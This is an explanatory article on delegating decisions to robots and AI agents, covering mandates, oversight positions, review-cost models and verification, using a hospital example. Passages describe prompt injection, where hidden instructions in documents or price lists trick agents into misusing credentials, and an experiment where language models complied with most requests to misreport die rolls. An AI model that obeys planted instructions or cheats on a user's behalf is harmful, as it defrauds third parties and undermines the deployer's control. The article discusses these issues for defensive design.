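# Delegating decisions to robots and AI: making it dependable, keeping people in command, and deciding who is responsible

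## Delegating a decision to a machine: the basic ideas

Delegation means letting another party decide or act on one's behalf, within limits, and relying on the result. People have always delegated to one another, and they now delegate to machines too. A driverless car chooses when to brake, a warehouse robot arm chooses how to grip a parcel, and an AI agent (an AI system that can take actions with tools, such as running code, sending messages or making purchases) chooses which commands to run on its user's computer. The practical questions are which decisions to hand over, how anyone can know that the machine will make them well enough, what people should do in the meantime, and who answers for the outcome. Engineers, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers all work on these questions, but they often use the same words in different senses.

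One example is a hospital delivery robot, a motorised cabinet on wheels that carries medicines from the pharmacy to the wards. A pharmacist loads it and enters a destination. The robot then decides how to get there, including whether to wait for a lift or go round a crowded corridor, and when to slow down for a patient on crutches.

### Tools, fixed rules and delegated decisions

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a robot in *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles things or positions them. "Actuated" means driven by motors or something similar. The draft of the next edition, *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), keeps that wording and defines autonomy as a machine's capacity to do the jobs it is meant for by relying on its present state and what it senses, with no person stepping in. A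 note adds that the degree of autonomy depends on both the quality of the machine's decisions and its independence from people. These are separate qualities, since a robot that nobody supervises may still decide badly. In what follows, "autonomy" means only the degree to which a machine decides and acts without a person's intervention.

The hospital could have bought a simpler cabinet, such as one that a person steers by remote control. That cabinet is a tool, and the person decides every turn. ISO similarly classes a remotely operated manipulator arm as a "robotic device", its term for a mechanism that lacks some characteristic of a robot. Or the hospital could have bought a cabinet that follows a guide strip on the floor and stops whenever its bumper touches something. This cabinet applies a fixed rule, because people chose the route when they laid the strip and the cabinet follows it on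 every trip. ISO calls vehicles that follow a predetermined path "automated guided vehicles" and reserves "mobile robot" for a robot that can travel under its own control.

People delegate a decision to a machine when they let it pick among options that nobody has settled in advance. A pharmacist using a robot in this way, for example, knows the goal and the limits but not which option it will pick.

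### What delegation involves

The standard theory of delegation comes from Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998), who argued in *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* that the notion of an "agent" rests on doing a task on someone's behalf, so a theory of agents first needs a theory of delegation. In their theory, one party, A, has a plan and gives another party, B, a part in it. Falcone and Castelfranchi set out the details a year later in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*. A delegates a task, which consists of an action and its intended result. In weak delegation, A counts on something B will do anyway. For example, a nurse might plan the noon medicine round around a robot's regular timetable. Strict delegation needs an agreement in which A asks, B accepts, and both know that A is relying on B.

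Does it make sense to delegate to something that has no mind? On this account it does, at least in the weak form, because the beliefs and goals that make up the delegation can all sit on A's side. The strict form is harder, since a robot does not accept a task as a colleague would. Doherty, Heintz and Landén (2011), in *A Delegation-Based Architecture for Collaborative Robotics*, dealt with this for a team of drones by giving "acceptance" a computational meaning. They write a task as

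τ = (α, φ, cons)

where φ is the goal, α a plan for reaching it, and cons a set of constraints such as deadlines and resources. A can delegate τ to B when four conditions hold: φ is A's goal, A believes that B can do τ, A believes that it depends on B for τ, and B believes that it can do τ. The last "belief" is the output of a calculation. Software checks whether the drone's capabilities, together with the limits on time, space and resources, leave any way of completing the task. If they do, the drone is committed to it.

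The notation also captures the distinction that matters most in practice, between closed and open delegation. In closed delegation, A fixes both the goal and the plan, as in "take lift B, turn left on the second floor, and stop at the third door". In open delegation, A fixes the goal but B may substitute its own plan, α′, within any constraints A sets, as in "get this to ward 6 by noon and keep out of the operating suite". Doherty and colleagues use the same three slots to adjust a drone's autonomy. The machine's freedom ranges from a great deal, when it is given only a goal and few constraints, to very little, when it is given a fixed sequence of actions and many constraints.

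Delegating openly saves effort, but Falcone and Castelfranchi give a better reason for it, which is that the person delegating usually lacks the local, up-to-date knowledge needed to give full instructions. The pharmacist, for example, does not know that a lift has just failed. They add that timing can be left open as well as method, as when the instruction is to act "if it is the case" and the other party must judge whether it is. This makes it harder to separate a fixed rule from a delegated decision. "Stop if the corridor is blocked" is a rule when a bumper switch determines whether the robot stops, but a delegated decision when software must judge from a camera image whether the bed ahead is parked or about to move.

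Falcone and Castelfranchi acknowledge that openness carries a risk, because a helper that is more capable of solving problems for itself is also more likely to do something the client did not expect. They describe a scale of help. At one end, the helper does literally what the client asked. Further along, it does more than that ("overhelp") or reaches the result by another method ("critical help"). At the other end, it drops the request in favour of some interest that the client had overlooked. A delivery robot that also collects the empty trays is overhelping. Few hospitals would want one that withheld a delivery because its software had inferred that the patient no longer needed the drug. A machine therefore needs a mandate that states what it may decide, for what goal, within which limits and until when.

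Checking the result is a separate action, which A can also delegate. Falcone and Castelfranchi list four arrangements: A checks, B checks its own work, a third party checks, or nobody does. The last can easily happen unintentionally, for instance when the pharmacy assumes that the ward confirms deliveries and the ward assumes that the robot's log is enough confirmation.

Castelfranchi (2009), in *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents*, distinguishes the basic notion of delegation from an institutional one, in which one agent also gives another powers, resources and some of its own responsibility or duty. Work on AI agents has adopted this institutional sense. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that delegation is more than splitting a job into parts because it assigns authority and responsibility, and so involves accountability. They distinguish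 it from the routine outsourcing that happens whenever a program calls a subroutine. People can give a machine powers and resources, such as door codes or a company credit card, but most roboticists who have written on whether responsibility can also pass to a machine think that it stays with people.

### What a body adds

An AI agent that books travel or edits files is not a robot under the ISO definition, because it has no moving parts. In *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*, Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues explicitly exclude software bots, voice assistants and large language models, however clever they are, but include many factory robots that have no AI. They warn against treating the ethics of robots as a simple extension of the ethics of AI, chiefly because robots apply physical force.

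A little mechanics shows what follows. A vehicle moving at speed v, which needs a time t to detect an obstacle and then brakes at a rate a, travels a distance

d = vt + v²/2a

before it stops. To take round numbers, a cabinet moving at 1 metre per second, with a detection time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 1 metre per second squared, needs 0.7 metres. At 1.5 metres per second it needs about 1.4 metres, twice as far for half as much speed again. If the machine relies on a person to notice the obstacle and press a button, and the person takes a full second, the first figure rises to 1.5 metres. So a robot's decision can be correct and still come too late, and no amount of good judgement removes the cabinet's inertia. Araiza-Illan and colleagues add that robots must compute within tighter limits of power and hardware than typical machine-learning systems, and that switching a robot off does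 not take it out of the room. A stalled cabinet still blocks the corridor.

Software agents can also do harm. Tomašev and colleagues count deleting a database, executing a trade and sending an external email among the acts that nobody can undo. But a software agent can often wait for an answer before it acts, which a moving robot often cannot do.

### Dependability and trust

Someone who delegates a decision to a machine wants the machine to have what computer engineers call dependability. Avizienis, Laprie, Randell and Landwehr (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, define this as the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted. Their second definition, which is easier to test, is the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Dependability has five attributes. Availability is readiness to give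 correct service, and reliability is continuity of that service once it has begun. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings. Integrity means that nobody has improperly altered the system, and maintainability means that engineers can repair and modify it. These attributes can conflict. A delivery robot that stops at every shadow may never hit anyone, but it will not deliver medicines to the ward. Someone also has to judge what is acceptable for a particular use before any test can show that a machine meets that standard.

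Trust is an attitude of the person who relies on the machine, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the machine that evidence can support or undermine. A pharmacist can trust a robot whose brakes are failing, or follow a sound one down the corridor because they are nervous about it. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "trust calibration" for matching trust to trustworthiness. They note that people quickly withdraw trust after an unexpected error and that current AI models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong, both of which make calibration harder.

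For ordinary equipment, trustworthiness is nearly the same as reliability. Michael Fisher, a computer scientist, argues that reliability is not enough once a machine makes its own decisions. In *Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*, a report by Fisher, Slavkovik and colleagues on a 2023 seminar, he adds "beneficiality", which means that people must also be able to believe that the robot decides for their benefit. A robotic cabinet that reliably takes the fastest route past sleeping patients at three in the morning would be reliable but would not meet Fisher's standard.

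### In the loop, on the loop, in command

European policy has settled on three phrases for how much of a decision people keep for themselves. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which the European Commission published, name all three as ways to secure oversight. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision cycle, though the group considered this neither possible nor desirable in many cases. With a human on the loop, a person can intervene while the system is being designed and monitor it in operation. A human in command can oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its wider effects on society, and decide when and how to use it.

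"Can intervene" is loose, though, because it covers both a pharmacist who must approve each detour and one who could forbid a detour but is away. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define the person's role more precisely by what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision comes out, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If the decision goes ahead by default but the person could have stopped or changed it, the person is on the loop and works as a switch. This definition is better because anyone can check it against the system's design. Baum and Laux accept its uncomfortable consequence that a person whose sign-off is compulsory is in the loop even when they sign without looking. The phrase describes the person's position in the process, not how well they do the job.

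Baum and Laux also divide the on-the-loop position by when the supervisor acts. A supervisor may watch live, review the logs each week and correct future behaviour, or set bounds beforehand and revise them with experience. Their example is a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could intervene. A person can influence the braking only by adjusting its thresholds in advance. The driver's position is different for each of these decisions, so asking whether the car has a human in the loop makes little sense without naming the decision.

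"Human in command" has a more political origin. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU's institutions, appears to have brought it into policy two years before the expert group wrote. The EESC (2017) adopted an opinion on AI on 31 May 2017. In the accompanying statement, *Artificial Intelligence*, its rapporteur Catelijne Muller said that people's command should go beyond technical control and cover "if, when and how" they use AI in everyday life. Later definitions sometimes omit this important "if". For example, *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes people in command as determining the AI's high-level functioning, which assumes that the AI will be used. In the hospital, managers are in command if they decide whether robots should carry medicines at all, on which floors and at what hours. They can be in command even when a robot runs all night with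 nobody in or on the loop.

Engineers were grading the division of work between people and computers long before these phrases reached policy. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), writing about remotely operated undersea vehicles, proposed ten levels, from a human making every decision to a computer making every decision. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) then observed that a system can sit at different levels for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Grinbaum, Chatila and colleagues (2017), summarising the advice of a French ethics commission, give the example of a drone that navigates for itself while a person interprets the pictures. Car makers use their own scale, from 0 for no automation to 5 for a car that drives itself everywhere. Baum and Laux object that such scales, which all suggest gradual change, hide an abrupt one. At level 5 of Sheridan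 and Verplank's scale, the computer acts "if the human approves"; at level 6 it gives the human "a restricted time to veto". If a phone call distracts the supervisor in the hospital, a level 5 robot waits for approval, while a level 6 robot acts once the time runs out.

### The parties, and four senses of "responsible"

The developer is the person or organisation that designs, builds or trains the system, and the deployer is the one that uses it for its own purposes, here the hospital. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction but uses the term "provider" for whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and then places it on the market or puts it into service. The supervisor, also called the operator, is the person who watches, approves or corrects the machine's decisions during use. Grinbaum and colleagues distinguish this professional, who knows something of how the robot works, from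 a user with no special knowledge of it, such as the nurse who empties the cabinet. Bystanders share the corridor with the robot but have not delegated anything to it or agreed to anything. Araiza-Illan and colleagues, discussing a robot that delivers pizza, mention people with pushchairs, children on their own and people who have difficulty moving, the last of whom are more common in a hospital than on a pavement.

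Suppose the cabinet runs over a visitor's foot. Causal responsibility belongs to whatever caused the injury, and Araiza-Illan and colleagues are willing to ascribe it to the robot. Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a job, such as a technician's duty to test the brakes. Moral responsibility concerns who ought to have acted differently and may deserve blame. Legal responsibility concerns who had to comply with the law and who must pay or face a penalty. These four kinds of responsibility can fall on different parties. In this example, the robot struck the foot, the technician skipped the test, the manager who halved the maintenance budget may deserve most of the blame, and the hospital pays the visitor.

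## Choosing which decisions to delegate and on what terms

Whoever pays for the visitor's injured foot, managers at the hospital had already decided to let a robot choose its own way down the corridor. They had to judge whether that decision was suitable to delegate and set the terms on which the robot would make it.

### Suitable and unsuitable decisions

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task that a delegator should weigh. Some, such as computing cost, mostly concern budgeting. Six bear on whether a machine should have the task at all: how severe an error would be, how reversible it would be, how easily the result can be checked, how uncertain the circumstances are, how much time is available, and how far success is a matter of taste.

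Severity and reversibility are easy to confuse. A delivery to the wrong ward may be serious if a patient is waiting for the drug, but a porter can correct it in ten minutes. An email that sends a diagnosis to the wrong address may do less immediate harm, but nobody can recall it. Tomašev and colleagues want tighter authority over irreversible acts. They also say that if a task fails, the system can reassign it automatically if it is reversible, but should stop the work or bring in a person if it is irreversible and critical.

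Ease of checking is perhaps the most useful criterion, because it can make up for weakness on the others. Tests can find a good share of the mistakes in a program's code before release, even if it makes many. But the check has to take less effort than doing the work, and it has to come before the result takes effect. Even if a wrong tablet is easy to identify, the pharmacist has to catch it before the patient swallows it.

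Tomašev and colleagues build a rule on this called "contract-first decomposition". A delegator hands over a task only if someone or something can verify the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator splits the task into smaller pieces until each can be verified. But correct pieces can still add up to a bad plan, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that a malicious user can break a harmful job into parts that each look harmless.

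Uncertainty can be a reason for or against delegating a decision. A robot is more likely to err in an unfamiliar corridor, but detailed instructions are also less useful there, which is why the route was left open. Time can also count either way. Circumstances may change during a job that runs for weeks, which is a reason for caution. But when a robot has half a second to brake, no person can make the decision instead, and the alternative to delegation is a slower robot. In matters of taste, a machine can draw twenty logos, but the client has to choose among them because only the client knows which one is right.

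Tomašev and colleagues would skip the formal delegation process entirely for short, predictable tasks with little at stake, because negotiating terms and verifying results can take more effort than such tasks are worth.

Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, asked what people want to delegate, whereas the criteria above concern what they ought to delegate. They assembled 100 tasks from research papers, the media and everyday life, and collected 992 usable responses from paid online workers in the United States. Each respondent rated one task for difficulty, risk and trust in the machine (and, in one version of the survey, for their own motivation), then chose a level of delegation from 1, where the person works alone, to 4, where the AI does. On average, respondents did not prefer full automation for any of the tasks. The most common choice was 2, where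 the person leads and the AI helps. The average was 3 for scheduling a business meeting, 2.4 for diagnosing flu, 1.8 for judging whether a defendant will reoffend, and 1.4 for serving on a jury.

Belief in the machine's ability correlated most strongly with willingness to delegate, at 0.52 in one version of the survey and 0.59 in the other. None of the three measures of risk, which included the impact of a failure, showed a significant correlation after Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of tests they ran. Respondents therefore seem to have considered whether the machine could do the job and hardly considered what would happen if it could not, which is a poor way to choose. The finding is not firm, though, because each task had only about five raters per version and their agreement was close to chance. Opinions of machine ability from 2019 are also well out of date. The survey is better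 evidence of what patients or staff may resist than of what a hospital should delegate.

### The expected-cost rule

A list of criteria gives no way to trade a possible error against an hour of someone's time. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* offered one, for the job of detecting faults, using expected-value decision theory. The analyst estimates how often the person and the machine would each miss a fault or raise a false alarm, weights those outcomes by their costs and by how common faults are, and picks whichever does better. If every error costs the same, this reduces to two expressions:

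cost of the machine = e₁L

cost of the person = e₂L + t

Here e₁ and e₂ are the error rates of the machine and the person, L is the loss from one error, and t is the cost of the person's time. The machine's running cost is small enough to ignore. When the machine errs more often than the person, delegation is cheaper as long as

L < t / (e₁ − e₂)

When the machine errs less often, delegation is cheaper whatever an error costs.

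Suppose the hospital is considering an AI agent that reorders supplies. The agent gets 2% of orders wrong and a human buyer 1%, but the buyer's time costs £8 an order. Using the buyer prevents one wrong order in every 100, at a cost of £800, so the agent is cheaper if a wrong order costs less than that.

Now add a reviewer, who spends £3 worth of time on each of the agent's orders and catches half its errors.

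| Cost of one error | Machine alone | Person alone | Machine with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| £200 | £4 | £10 | £5 |
| £800 | £16 | £16 | £11 |
| £2,000 | £40 | £28 | £23 |

If an error costs £800, the agent costs 0.02 × 800 = £16 an order, the buyer costs 8 + 0.01 × 800 = £16, and the agent with a reviewer costs 3 + 0.01 × 800 = £11. Review brings the agent's error rate down to the buyer's for £5 less than the buyer costs, so on these figures the buyer should never do the job alone. Review is worth paying for once an error costs more than £300.

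The result depends heavily on how accurate the reviewer is. If the reviewer catches fewer than about 19% of the errors, using either the agent alone or the buyer alone is always cheaper, whatever an error costs. Reviewers also make mistakes, and the rule in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) counts these as well as the reviewer's time. Suppose the reviewer wrongly overturns one in a hundred of the agent's correct orders, and each of these mistakes also costs £800. That adds £7.84 to the cost of review, bringing it to £18.84 and making it the most expensive of the three options instead of the cheapest.

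The share of errors a reviewer catches depends on effort and workload. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models this share as 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs), where s is the effort spent on checking and α scales how effective that effort is. With α at 1, half a unit of effort catches half the errors, one unit catches two thirds, and two units catch only four fifths. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) adds that a reviewer becomes less reliable as referred cases pile up, so sending more cases for review can make each review worse.

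A deployer can also apply the arithmetic case by case. In the model of *Act or Escalate?* (2026), an agent acts alone when its estimated chance of being right is at least 1 minus the ratio of the labour cost to the error cost. If labour costs £8 and an error costs £800, the threshold is 99%. This assumes the person never makes mistakes, and allowing for a 1% error rate by the buyer lowers the threshold to 98%. Both thresholds require an unbiased estimate from the agent, and the paper proves that expected cost rises with any systematic bias.

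A further complication is that errors spread. If the purchasing agent miscounts the gloves on Monday and nobody notices, Tuesday's order starts from the wrong figure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts this into a formula for the expected cost per action:

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

where a is the share of actions that go unreviewed, c is the cost of a review, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β measures how strongly errors spread. If β is zero, the best policy is all or nothing, with review of everything when h exceeds c and of nothing otherwise. If errors do spread, a mixture can be best. In the worked examples, an agent whose expected harm per action is about a third of the review cost should take 78% of its actions unreviewed. When harm reaches 80% of the review cost, that share falls to 8%. The model is conceptual and its numbers are illustrative,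 but the steepness of the fall is worth knowing about. A modest rise in the stakes can turn light sampling into review of nearly everything.

### What an average cost conceals

All these formulas average over cases, and an average can hide a rare, catastrophic loss. Suppose one order in a million leaves the hospital without a vital drug in an emergency, with a loss equivalent to £50 million. That adds £50 to the expected cost of every order, more than any figure in the table, but a trial of 10,000 orders would have only a 1% chance of including such a case. Some losses are also too large for an organisation to survive, even if they would average out over a million orders.

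The rule also doesn't account for who bears the loss. Suppose a wrong order costs £2,000, of which £200 falls on the hospital and £1,800 on patients whose treatment is late. If the hospital counts only its own losses, the top row of the table applies, so it runs the agent alone and saves the reviewer's £3. Once everyone's losses are counted, the bottom row applies, and running the agent alone costs £17 more per order than running it with a reviewer. The purchasing office can make the wrong choice without being callous, because the patients' losses never appear in its accounts.

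Rights are even harder to quantify. A person whom the state refuses a disability benefit has a right to hear the reasons and dispute them, even if the refusal was correct. An estimate of the harm from wrong decisions therefore cannot account for this right.

### Decisions that people may want to keep

Some people therefore argue that humans should make certain decisions regardless of error rates. Their main examples are the use of force and decisions with legal effect on a person, such as a criminal sentence.

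According to Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the International Committee of the Red Cross called in 2021 for effective human supervision of autonomous weapons, with timely intervention and deactivation, and for a ban on those that select human targets and apply force to them. It did so partly because it is hard to anticipate and limit what such weapons will do. Better engineering could weaken that argument, but it would not answer Filler's argument in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that a machine can follow the rules more consistently than a frightened soldier and still be unable to recognise mercy. An attack that complies with every rule can still be wrong, and a person can hold fire for a reason that the rules do not cover.

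The argument for leaving legal decisions to people is that a defendant can argue with a judge, who can be persuaded and has to answer for the outcome. European data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions that have legal effects, with some exceptions. But the argument depends on the person giving the case a real hearing, and an official who signs two hundred refusals a day without reading them decides in name only.

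Refusing to delegate can also lead to deaths. In *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility*, Millar and Kerr ask readers to think of some robots as experts instead of tools. They argue that if an expert robot consistently does better than human experts, it should sometimes have the authority to decide even when the humans disagree. Arithmetic partly supports them. When a doctor and a diagnostic system disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so whichever is more accurate overall must be right in most of their disagreements. If that is the system, always letting the doctor decide would harm patients. But a doctor who overruled the system only in the kinds of case it handles badly could do better than either alone. In a summary of the chapter, Kerr (2019) acknowledges that it does not assess the reliability and trust that a decision to delegate requires, which a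 hospital would most need to know about.

Filler is firm that judgement belongs to commanders, but similarly argues that a commander who chooses a slower or less discriminating human process, when a well-constrained AI system would spare more civilians, has accepted avoidable deaths. MacIntosh (2017) goes further, arguing that deploying a robot is ethically much like deploying a soldier, a police officer or a lawyer. On this view, we already have legal and moral rules for deputies whom nobody directly controls, so the only new problem is the limits of the technology at a given time.

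Much of this dispute depends on whether people object to bad outcomes or to the wrong party deciding. If they object to outcomes, properly measured error rates settle the matter, and a policy of never delegating is hard to defend. The claim to a hearing holds however accurate machines become, but it does not require a person to make every decision. An agency could let a machine grant benefits and send every proposed refusal to an official, since a successful applicant has nothing to dispute.

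The use of force is the hardest decision to delegate. Filler would let a commander approve categories of target and limits in advance and leave execution to the system. Devitt proposes doing this through an "advance control directive", a document modelled on the directives in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. Under both proposals a person still exercises judgement, but does so before the particular case arises. That seems more defensible when the target is an incoming missile than when it is a person, who could surrender.

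### Writing the mandate

Less dramatic uses also need a mandate like Devitt's directive. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) treats delegation to an AI agent as a contract whose conditions the system checks each time the agent tries to act. In one of its examples, an agent may read an employee's mailbox only while it operates inside the company network. The paper contrasts this with OAuth 2.0, a common standard for letting one application use another on a person's behalf. An OAuth token's contents are fixed once issued, so it does not respond to changing circumstances.

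Here is what a mandate might contain for the hospital's two machines.

| Term | Delivery robot | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Bring each ward its medicines by the time on the label | Keep two to four weeks of listed supplies |
| Operating conditions | Floors 1 to 4, 6 am to 10 pm, no fire alarm | Stock count less than a day old |
| Permissions | Call lifts and open ward doors, except the operating suite | Read stock records, order from approved suppliers |
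| Limits | 1 metre per second, and a tested limit on pushing force | £500 an order, £2,000 a week |
| Expiry | End of a three-month trial | Friday at 5 pm |
| Revocation | Any nurse can stop it, and a porter moves it aside | The head buyer cancels its access and open orders |
| Further delegation | None | Price comparison only |

The goal needs an upper bound as well as a lower one. An agent told only to avoid running out of gloves could order far too many. Tomašev and colleagues describe the general problem, in which a system meets the objective as written but defeats the intention behind it. Operating conditions are useful only if something can detect when they no longer hold. A clock can enforce "6 am to 10 pm", but with "when the corridor is quiet" the robot also has to decide what counts as quiet.

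Tomašev and colleagues suggest granting standing access for routine, reversible work. In high-stakes settings, they would grant access only for as long as a task needs it, in some cases after a person approves. They also want permissions to specify which operations are allowed, such as reading certain rows of a database but not changing them. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting AI models to tools, does not support this by itself because it gives a caller access to either the whole tool or none of it.

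A person can delegate spending through AP2, a payment protocol in which they sign a digital mandate authorising an agent to spend. The budget limits the financial loss, but it doesn't ensure that the agent buys anything worth having, and AP2 includes no means of getting the money back.

These limits should hold even when the agent acts wrongly. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or document that trick an agent into misusing its valid credentials. Ibrahim and Li therefore argue for enforcing limits through fixed rules in the surrounding system instead of relying on the model to follow them. The equivalent in a robot is a speed limiter that the navigation software cannot override.

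An expiry date means someone must review the delegation before it continues. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) treat an agent that acts after its authorisation expires as the same kind of security threat as one that overspends or uses a permission it was not given. They also tie each authorisation to a human principal, so that an agent's actions can be traced to a person.

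Revoking authority works differently for software and robots. Tomašev and colleagues propose "circuit breakers" that cancel an agent's access automatically when its reputation score drops or its behaviour looks suspicious. A delivery robot that loses its authority halfway through a lift door still blocks the door, so its mandate has to specify what it does next: stop where it is, finish the trip, or go to a safe place.

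The people who sign a mandate should also understand it. Devitt recommends simulations that run at a human pace, slowing down the choices of a very fast system and speeding up those of a slow one, such as an underwater drone that acts only occasionally. The same exercise would help hospital managers, who will never watch three months of deliveries in real time.

### Narrowing permissions along a chain

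An AI agent can pass parts of its task to other agents, and those agents can do the same. Ibrahim and Li, like Tomašev and colleagues, require permissions to narrow at each step, a property known as attenuation. If P₁ is the set of things the first agent may do, and P₂ and P₃ are the sets for the next two, then

P₃ ⊆ P₂ ⊆ P₁

and no later agent's authority may outlast that of the agent that appointed it.

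Suppose the purchasing agent asks a second agent to compare glove prices and gives it access to three suppliers' price lists for an hour, with no power to order. One list is in German, so the second agent asks a third to translate it and gives it access to that file alone for ten minutes. If the list contains a hidden instruction to order 10,000 boxes, the third agent cannot obey it. But it could still return a false price, and the purchasing agent might act on it. Narrowing access limits what each agent can do directly, but bad information can still reach an agent with more power.

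When an agent grants money from its budget to another agent, the system has to subtract the grant from what the first agent has left. Otherwise, an agent with £500 could give two others £500 each. Both grants would satisfy the rule above, but together they would be twice what the hospital allowed.

Tomašev and colleagues would also restrict which permissions an agent may pass on, because an agent that is good at a task may be bad at judging who else can do it well. For long chains of delegation they propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either take on full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. Stopping to ask makes sense, but taking on liability works only if a company or person with money backs the agent, since an agent that owns nothing cannot compensate anyone.

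### How the form of the instruction affects honesty

Danger can come from the person writing the instruction as well as from the machine or an attacker. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people could profit by cheating through a machine. In the basic task, a participant saw ten die rolls and received one US cent for each point reported, so reporting a two as a six earned four extra cents.

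The first study had 597 participants in four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves, and 95% were honest. The other three had to delegate the reporting to a machine. One of these groups wrote rules stating what the machine should report for each roll, and about 75% asked for honest reports. Another trained the machine by choosing one of three sets of example reports, and honesty fell to about 50%. The last group set a dial with seven positions between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and only about 15% chose full accuracy. A second study, with 801 participants, made delegation optional. About half delegated, and their results were very similar to those in the first study.

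Köbis and colleagues explain this by arguing that people find cheating morally easier when they don't have to spell out the lie. Someone who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" has plainly ordered a lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine. But part of the drop may come from the dial's format. Only one of its seven positions counted as honest, so random choices would have produced an honesty rate of 14%, very close to the actual result. The main findings still held when the team analysed the size of the reported rolls instead, so the format cannot be the whole explanation.

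Delegating to a machine did not in itself seem to make people much more dishonest. In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, by the participants' own classification, with no significant difference between the two kinds of agent. A fourth study used a tax task in which 35% of declared earnings went to the Red Cross. Participants intended machine agents to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents 85.0%, a small but real difference. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that delegation had a good effect in a game where a group must contribute enough to avert a shared loss. The form of the delegation and the incentives around it appear to matter more than whether the agent is a machine.

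One reason to be cautious about open delegation is that leaving the method to the machine lets a person avoid knowing how it gets its results. A manager who tells an AI purchasing agent to "minimise cost" need never ask whether it lied to a supplier, so the mandate should name the forbidden methods.

Explicit prohibitions also worked best on the machines. Köbis and colleagues asked four language models to cheat outright. Without added safeguards, Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of these requests in the die task, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98%. A general reminder about fairness and integrity changed little except in GPT-4. The most effective measure was a flat ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models, but a deployer can easily repeat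 the test on the model it plans to use.

The human agents, by contrast, complied with only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though compliance would have earned them more money. This matters for MacIntosh's comparison between a robot and a deputised soldier or police officer, because part of the protection in deputising a person is that the person may refuse a bad order even if the mandate doesn't mention refusal. A hospital that replaces a human buyer with an AI agent loses this check unless it provides one another way.

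## Showing that the machine can be depended on

Even with a carefully written mandate, a hospital needs evidence that the machine will keep to it and decide well within it. Engineers can run the machine many times and count its failures, prove mathematically that its software has certain properties, or add a second device that takes over when the first goes wrong. None of these methods is enough by itself, so a hospital would need to combine them for serious work.

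### What a record without failures shows

Suppose the delivery robot makes 300 trial trips and never hits anyone. If the chance of a collision on each trip is p, and the trips are independent, the chance of n trips without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. To see which collision rates the trial has ruled out, find the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

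Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a robot makes 300 trips without hitting anyone, the 95% upper limit on its collision rate is about 1%. A robot with a higher rate would probably have hit someone during the trial. The true rate may be far lower, but the trial can't show that. In a hospital where robots make 100 trips a day, a 1% rate would mean one collision a day on average, so 300 trips without a collision are poor evidence of safety. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million trips without a collision.

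The derivation also assumes that the trial trips resemble the trips the robot will make later. Three hundred runs down one empty corridor at night are closer, as evidence, to a single trial than to 300. Software agents are easier to test many times because a developer can run thousands of copies at once on simulated tasks, but those tasks may resemble real work less than one corridor resembles another.

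Kalra and Paddock applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher death rate, the cars must cover 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

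*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports an interview with an architect of driver-assistance systems whose target is a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years of continuous driving by one car.

### Waymo's driving record

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has driven almost the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

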